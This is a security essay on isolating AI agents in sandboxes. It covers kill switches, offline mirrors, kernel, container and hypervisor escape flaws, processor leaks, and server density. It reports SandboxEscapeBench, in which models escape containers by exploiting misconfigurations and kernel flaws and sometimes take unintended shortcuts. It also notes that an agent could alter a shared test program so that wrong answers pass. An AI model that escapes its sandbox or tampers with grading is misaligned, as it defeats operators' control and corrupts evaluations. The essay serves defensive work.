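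The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* points out that the switch doesn't prevent a model from attempting something risky. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the job's own processes may keep running after the model's output stops. A script that the agent launched earlier could therefore keep sending data. A complete halt would also freeze the job's sandboxes and close their network access. DSec can already pause every sandbox in a training job and change a sandbox's network rules while it runs.

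### Working without the internet

An agent with no network access can still read, edit and test code that is already in its sandbox, which covers much of software engineering. It can't install a missing package, check current documentation, push its work or test its program against a live service. Operators can provide substitutes for some of this access.

| What the agent needs | Substitute | What the substitute lacks |
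|---|---|---|
| Packages | A mirror | Packages that nobody has copied |
| Documentation and web search | Saved web pages | Recent changes and unsaved pages |
| Pushing code | A proxy that holds the token | Repositories outside the session |
| An outside service | A local imitation | The real service's faults and delays |

OpenAI uses saved web pages on a large scale, creating what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an offline world. Agents can practise browsing on indexed and cached web material without touching live sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. Saved pages probably teach an agent to find and read information well enough, but they work less well for tasks such as booking or buying, where the site has to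 respond to the agent's actions.

Substitutes also have to be reliable, because a failed mirror makes correct work look wrong. Huang and colleagues run several copies of each mirror behind one shared address, and network switches redirect traffic within seconds if a copy fails. The sandboxes' filters should not need to change when this happens, because the address stays the same.

Changing permissions by stage reduces the conflict further. DSec can update a sandbox's network rules between stages of a task. The date-bug task, for example, could have access to a package mirror while trusted set-up commands install its dependencies, then no network while the agent works or the final tests run. Operators should open the network early and narrow it as the task goes on, because if the sandbox regains wide access after the agent has handled private data, a hostile package can then send out anything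 it collected earlier.

User sessions are harder because nobody knows in advance which sites a request will need. Claude Code's proxy asks the user to confirm each new domain. This interrupts the user much less often than asking about every command, but a user in a hurry may approve an unfamiliar domain without checking it.

For training, I think the default should be a closed network with mirrors and saved pages, since the operator chooses the tasks and can supply what they need. For user sessions, the first control to add is a credential proxy with narrow permissions, followed by a domain allowlist. An operator could also do the web reading in a second sandbox that holds no private files or credentials and passes its findings to the main one. A hostile instruction might still reach the main agent in those findings, but the main sandbox would have no open connection to the attacker's server.

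## Escapes and leaks between sandboxes

File rules, allowlists and credential proxies protect the host only while the sandbox boundary holds. In an escape, code breaks through that boundary. In a leak, code stays inside its sandbox but obtains information about other sandboxes through hardware or memory that they share.

Flaws in the Linux kernel mostly threaten containers. Flaws in the software that sets up containers are a risk while a container is starting. Virtual machines depend on the hypervisor and its helper programs for isolation. Leaks through the processor can cross all these boundaries, and a misconfiguration can break any of them.

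### Flaws in a shared kernel

On 29 April 2026, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux flaw its researchers had found with the help of an AI tool. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces it to a 2017 change that let the kernel encrypt data in place, using the same memory for input and output. When a program passed a file to this code, the input was the kernel's cached copy of the file. One encryption method also wrote four bytes of scratch data past the end of its output. A program could therefore change the cached copy of a file it was only allowed to read.

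The file on disk stayed the same, so tools that check files for tampering found nothing, but every process on that kernel then read the altered cached copy. Containers built from the same image layers share one cached copy of each file, which saves memory on a dense server but also let one sandbox change what other sandboxes ran.

Kernel developers had fixed the flaw on 1 April, four weeks before the disclosure, but many Linux distributions had not yet shipped the fix. A working exploit was public within a day. Ubuntu first released a setting that disabled the faulty module and later published repaired kernels.

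Daytona, which rents out agent sandboxes, was partway through moving its servers to a newer kernel when the flaw became public. Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) reports that code in one customer's sandbox could have altered cached files that other customers on the same server were reading. Its engineers saw no escape to the host and no sign that anyone had used the flaw. They fixed every affected server within 12 hours and paused new sign-ups until then, so that an attacker couldn't open an account to exploit it.

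Operators who couldn't update their kernels had to block the faulty code another way, and Docker (2026) describes how difficult that was. Its engineers first changed the system-call filter to refuse the type of socket the exploit needs. But an older system call can create the same socket, and it passes its arguments through memory, which a filter can't read. So they blocked the whole call, which cut off the network for many 32-bit programs. The next version moved the rule to AppArmor and SELinux, which check the request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used.

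MicroVMs should limit this kind of flaw to one sandbox, because each guest has its own kernel and page cache. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, says the design of E2B's Firecracker sandboxes kept them safe. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the reasoning is sound. DeepSeek's shared mapping complicates this reasoning a little, because many guests read one cached copy on the host. Sharing is safe as long as the hypervisor blocks guests from writing to that copy.

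Copy Fail was one of many kernel flaws. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, describes another in the kernel's packet filter, where a single wrong character allowed a container breakout. The developers fixed it on 5 February, and the first public exploit appeared in April, so operators had about two months to update. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*, which the university keeps for its own staff, has nine entries for 2026. All nine have a patch and public exploit code, and attackers have used two.

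Each kernel update normally means restarting the server, which ends every container on it.

### Flaws in container software

Docker and many other container platforms set up each container with a program named runc, which hides sensitive kernel files by mounting harmless ones over them. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announces three flaws in this setup. A malicious configuration could swap one of the paths while runc was working, making it expose a sensitive file or write to the wrong one. The third flaw could also stop runc from applying a container's AppArmor profile, the control that DeepSeek uses to keep agents away from leftover answers.

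An attacker needed to control how a container was created. An agent that only runs commands in an existing container can't do that, but an agent that writes Dockerfiles (build instructions for images) might be able to. A platform whose agents build their own training environments should therefore treat the resulting images as untrusted.

The project warned software suppliers privately on 16 October 2025 and published the repaired versions on 5 November. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) is dated 4 November, so Ubuntu users had a fix at about the time the flaws became public. That fix caused faults, which Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025) corrected twenty days later. In an early version of the patches, the new path checks sometimes failed on busy machines, which is a particular concern for dense servers. Sarai estimated a worst-case failure rate of about 3% from deliberately harsh tests. At that rate,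 about 250 containers in a burst of 8,192 would fail to start. The public release retries the checks more often.

Sarai recommends user namespaces, which map the root account inside a container to an ordinary account on the host. The host's permission checks then block the harmful writes that the first two flaws depend on. This suits agents, which often run as root inside the sandbox. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without a user namespace insecure by design.

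A misconfigured container can let an agent escape without any software flaw. An operator might start the container in privileged mode, which removes most of its restrictions, or give it access to Docker's control socket so that the agent can start its own containers. The agent could then use the socket to start a container with access to the whole host. An agent that needs Docker is much safer running its own copy inside a microVM.

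### Flaws around virtual machines

Firecracker had two security advisories in early 2026, and neither flaw allowed an easy escape. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an error in an optional way of connecting virtual devices, which affected only operators who had turned it on. A guest's root user could crash the Firecracker process or, under further conditions, perhaps run code on the host. The April bulletin listed versions that already contained the fix and credited Anthropic with reporting the flaw. The other flaw was in the jailer, the program that confines Firecracker. According to Lutra Security's *Arbitrary Host File Overwrite via Symlink in Firecracker Jailer* (2026), an attacker needed a host account with write access to the jailer's folders, so code in a guest couldn't exploit it.

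Kata Containers fared worse, with two critical flaws appearing on the same day. Kata can pass a guest's file requests to a helper program on the host, a design that Firecracker's developers avoided. In one configuration, Kata ran that helper as root with the helper's confinement switched off. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), an August entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, explains that an attacker with root in the guest could send requests straight to the helper and gain root on the host. Version 3.31.0 fixed this flaw. vuln.today reports that the second flaw let a user who requested a Kata container choose the configuration file that Kata loaded on the host, and that file named the programs to run as root. Kata 4.0.0 removed the setting that allowed this.

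KVM, the hypervisor inside the Linux kernel, matters more than any of these because Firecracker, Kata and QEMU commonly run on it. On 6 July 2026, a researcher disclosed Januscape, a flaw that had been in KVM since 2010, in the code that merges two layers of address tables for nested virtual machines. KVM sometimes reused a merged table that had the right address but the wrong role, and could then keep using memory it had already freed. The fix adds one condition, that the role must match as well as the address, as the University of Michigan explains.

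Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) says that fixed kernels came out two days before the disclosure, but that Talos Linux, a distribution for container clusters, had no fixed release yet. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, listed fixes as pending for all seven affected Ubuntu releases on 11 July. Arnold writes that the public exploit crashes the host and that, by some reports, a full escape exists.

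Only hosts that let guests run their own virtual machines were exposed, and operators could protect themselves by turning that feature off. An operator who runs microVMs directly on physical servers loses little by doing so. A company that runs microVMs on rented cloud machines depends on the feature, so its provider has to leave it on and wait for the patch. This is another reason to prefer gVisor on ordinary cloud machines.

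The Hacker News (2026) reports that the same researcher published ITScape in June, the first public demonstration of an escape from KVM on Arm. The escape exploits a timing error in the code that emulates an interrupt controller.

gVisor has a short public record. OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) describes a flaw that let unprivileged users read restricted files because gVisor's launcher briefly kept root-like permissions. The entry dates from March 2025, and *CVE-2025-2713* (2025), a page on a site that tracks exploits, says that only versions from before late March 2024 were affected. Users who kept gVisor up to date therefore had the fix a year before the flaw became public. A short list could mean careful design, or simply that fewer people have looked. It is certainly shorter than the Linux kernel's, which covers a much larger body of code.

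### Whether AI models can break out

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can escape a container. The researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, run each attempt in a container inside a virtual machine. The model succeeds if it submits a secret text stored in a file in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so the test doesn't endanger the researchers' own computers. The researchers tell the model that it is in a container and should get out, but not which weakness is present.

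The benchmark has 18 tasks. Eight involve configuration mistakes, such as privileged mode or an exposed Docker socket. The other ten involve published flaws in kernels and container software, the newest from 2024. Each model made five attempts at each task. The researchers first allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then tested newer models with 100 million.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful escapes |
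|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

The last four figures are estimates from the failure counts that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming 90 attempts per model. The larger token limit accounts for some of the improvement. In the first round, no model solved any task in the two hardest categories. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once.

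A host with current software and careful settings has none of these 18 weaknesses, so the results don't show that a model can break out of such a host. Some of the kernels in the test are about ten years old. The results are still relevant to the days after a new flaw becomes public. Claude Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks roughly doubled when the researchers told it which weakness was present, and a published advisory gives everyone the same hint. Many attempts cost around a dollar, so an operator who takes a week to patch can no longer count on exploits being hard to write.

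While developing the benchmark, the researchers also found models taking four unintended shortcuts. Two used the virtual machine's well-known default login, and two used a kernel flaw other than the intended one. Fixing the publicized flaw is therefore not enough if an older one is still open.

Failed escape attempts also did damage. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in about half to two thirds of the other new models' failures. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape, reasoning that it would attract attention and end the attack. On a dense server, a crash would also stop every other container on the same kernel.

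The benchmark doesn't cover stronger boundaries such as gVisor and Firecracker, and *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative security study, notes that no equivalent test of AI agents exists for them. The benchmark also excludes unpublished flaws, although AI tools already help people find these, as the discovery of Copy Fail shows. Marchand and colleagues conclude that plain Docker isolation is insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the minimum and to put a restricted container inside it, which is close to how DeepSeek runs its containers.

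### Leaks through the processor

A processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the caches. In a Spectre attack, a program times its own memory accesses to detect these traces, and can sometimes infer another program's data from them. Related attacks read data left in small buffers inside the core, which the two threads of an SMT core share.

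In 2023, Weissman and colleagues ran known attacks of both kinds against Firecracker and found that it added little protection of its own. One variant worked against Firecracker's virtual machines but not against ordinary processes, and Amazon's recommended defences didn't stop it. Another still worked with those defences on and SMT turned off. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer processors block many of the attacks in hardware. A small hypervisor still gives attackers less code to probe, but protection against processor leaks has to come from the chip, its microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor) and the kernels.

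VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, affected much newer chips, including all of AMD's Zen generations up to Zen 5. Code in a guest could influence the processor's branch predictions so that the QEMU process on the host leaked its own memory, at about 32 bytes per second on Zen 4. Linux now clears the processor's record of past branches before control passes from a guest to a process like QEMU. This adds little overhead in ordinary use, but more for guests that rely heavily on emulated devices.

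Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026060354*, a summary of 2026 updates to the SUSE Linux kernel, describes a more serious processor flaw, an error in how AMD's Zen 2 processors handle their cache of decoded instructions. It can let code gain privileges across boundaries, including from a guest to the host. AMD's later generations are apparently unaffected, but an operator who fills old servers with sandboxes to save money could be exposed.

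### What the defences cost

**Turning off SMT** stops leaks between two threads running on the same core at the same time. The server loses half its hardware threads but much less than half its capacity. The loss matters least on servers that run out of memory before processor time. Programs that take turns on a core can still leak information through the traces they leave there.

Core scheduling lets an operator keep SMT on while allowing only one customer's processes to share a core at a time. DeepSeek's groups follow priority class and don't ensure this, so each customer would need a separate group. If a customer has only one sandbox on the server and it runs a single-threaded command, the core's other thread sits idle, as it would with SMT off. The gain over turning SMT off is largest when each customer has many busy sandboxes.

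The kernel can flush buffers and branch records whenever a core switches from one sandbox to another. Each flush takes time, and the processor then runs more slowly until it has rebuilt what was cleared. A core switches more often with a dozen sandboxes than with one, so this defence slows the processor more as density rises.

When two programs read the same copy of a library in memory, they share its cached data, so one can time its own reads to learn which parts the other has just used. Separate copies prevent this but use more memory. If 800 microVMs each read the same 360 MB of files, separate copies take 288 GB, while a single copy takes 0.36 GB. An operator can instead keep one copy per customer, shared among that customer's sandboxes, which takes 18 GB for 50 customers.

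### Why density raises the stakes

An escape to the host exposes everything on the server, so the harm from one successful attack grows with the number of sandboxes there. On a DeepSeek server at its highest reported density, one escape could expose 3,200 containers.

Higher density also makes each sandbox more likely to share its server with hostile code. If one sandbox in 10,000 contains code that can exploit an open flaw, a sandbox on a server with 100 sandboxes has about a 1% chance of sharing it with such code. On a server with 3,200 sandboxes, the chance is 27%. Attackers on a commercial platform can improve their chances of reaching a target by creating many sandboxes until one lands on the same server.

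Short sandbox lifetimes limit slow leaks but don't rule out attacks. DeepSeek's median container lives for 17.4 minutes, in which an attacker reading 32 bytes per second would get only about 33 KB. However, that attacker could read a 32-byte encryption key in one second after finding it, and faster attacks such as Copy Fail need only seconds. A hostile sandbox may also stay much longer than its neighbours. If a server holds 1,048 containers that live for an average of 29 minutes (the earlier estimate for DeepSeek's fleet), a sandbox that stays for three hours shares the server with about 6,500 newcomers as well as the containers present at the start.

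Short lifetimes help more with patching. An operator can stop sending new sandboxes to a server, wait for most of the current ones to finish and then install the new kernel. Some sandboxes run for hours, but the operator can snapshot the remaining microVMs and restore them on a patched server. A restored guest still has the old guest kernel in memory, so this protects the host but not the guest.

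Layered boundaries are a better defense. An attacker in one of DeepSeek's containers needs flaws in both the virtual machine's kernel and the hypervisor to reach the host. The layers protect less well when flaws in both become known at about the same time. In the first week of July 2026, UW–Madison added Januscape and Bad Epoll, a Linux kernel flaw that attackers were already using, to its list. An operator who was slow to patch and allowed nested virtual machines could have had known holes in both layers at once. The outer layer also doesn't protect the other containers inside the same virtual machine.

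Giving each customer a whole server prevents attacks between customers on that machine, whatever the flaw. Daytona's account supports this, because only the servers with more than one customer exposed customers to each other. The added cost depends almost entirely on the customer's size. A training job with 32,000 microVMs needs 40 servers at 800 microVMs each, whether or not the servers are shared. By contrast, 1,000 customers with 40 microVMs each would fit on 50 shared servers but would need 1,000 if each had its own.

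A provider with many small customers can limit how many servers each one uses. If it places those 40,000 microVMs at random on the 50 servers, each server holds microVMs from about 550 customers, and an escape threatens all of them. Confining each customer to two servers cuts that number to about 40 without extra hardware. The drawback is uneven load, because a customer who starts 40 sandboxes at once puts 20 on each of two servers, where their tool calls compete for the same cores.

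Giving each customer separate servers doesn't protect a customer from its own agents. All the sandboxes in a training run belong to one company, but an agent that altered a shared test program in the page cache could make other agents' wrong answers pass. Training operators therefore also have reason to patch quickly and to keep grading sandboxes on different servers from the agents being graded.
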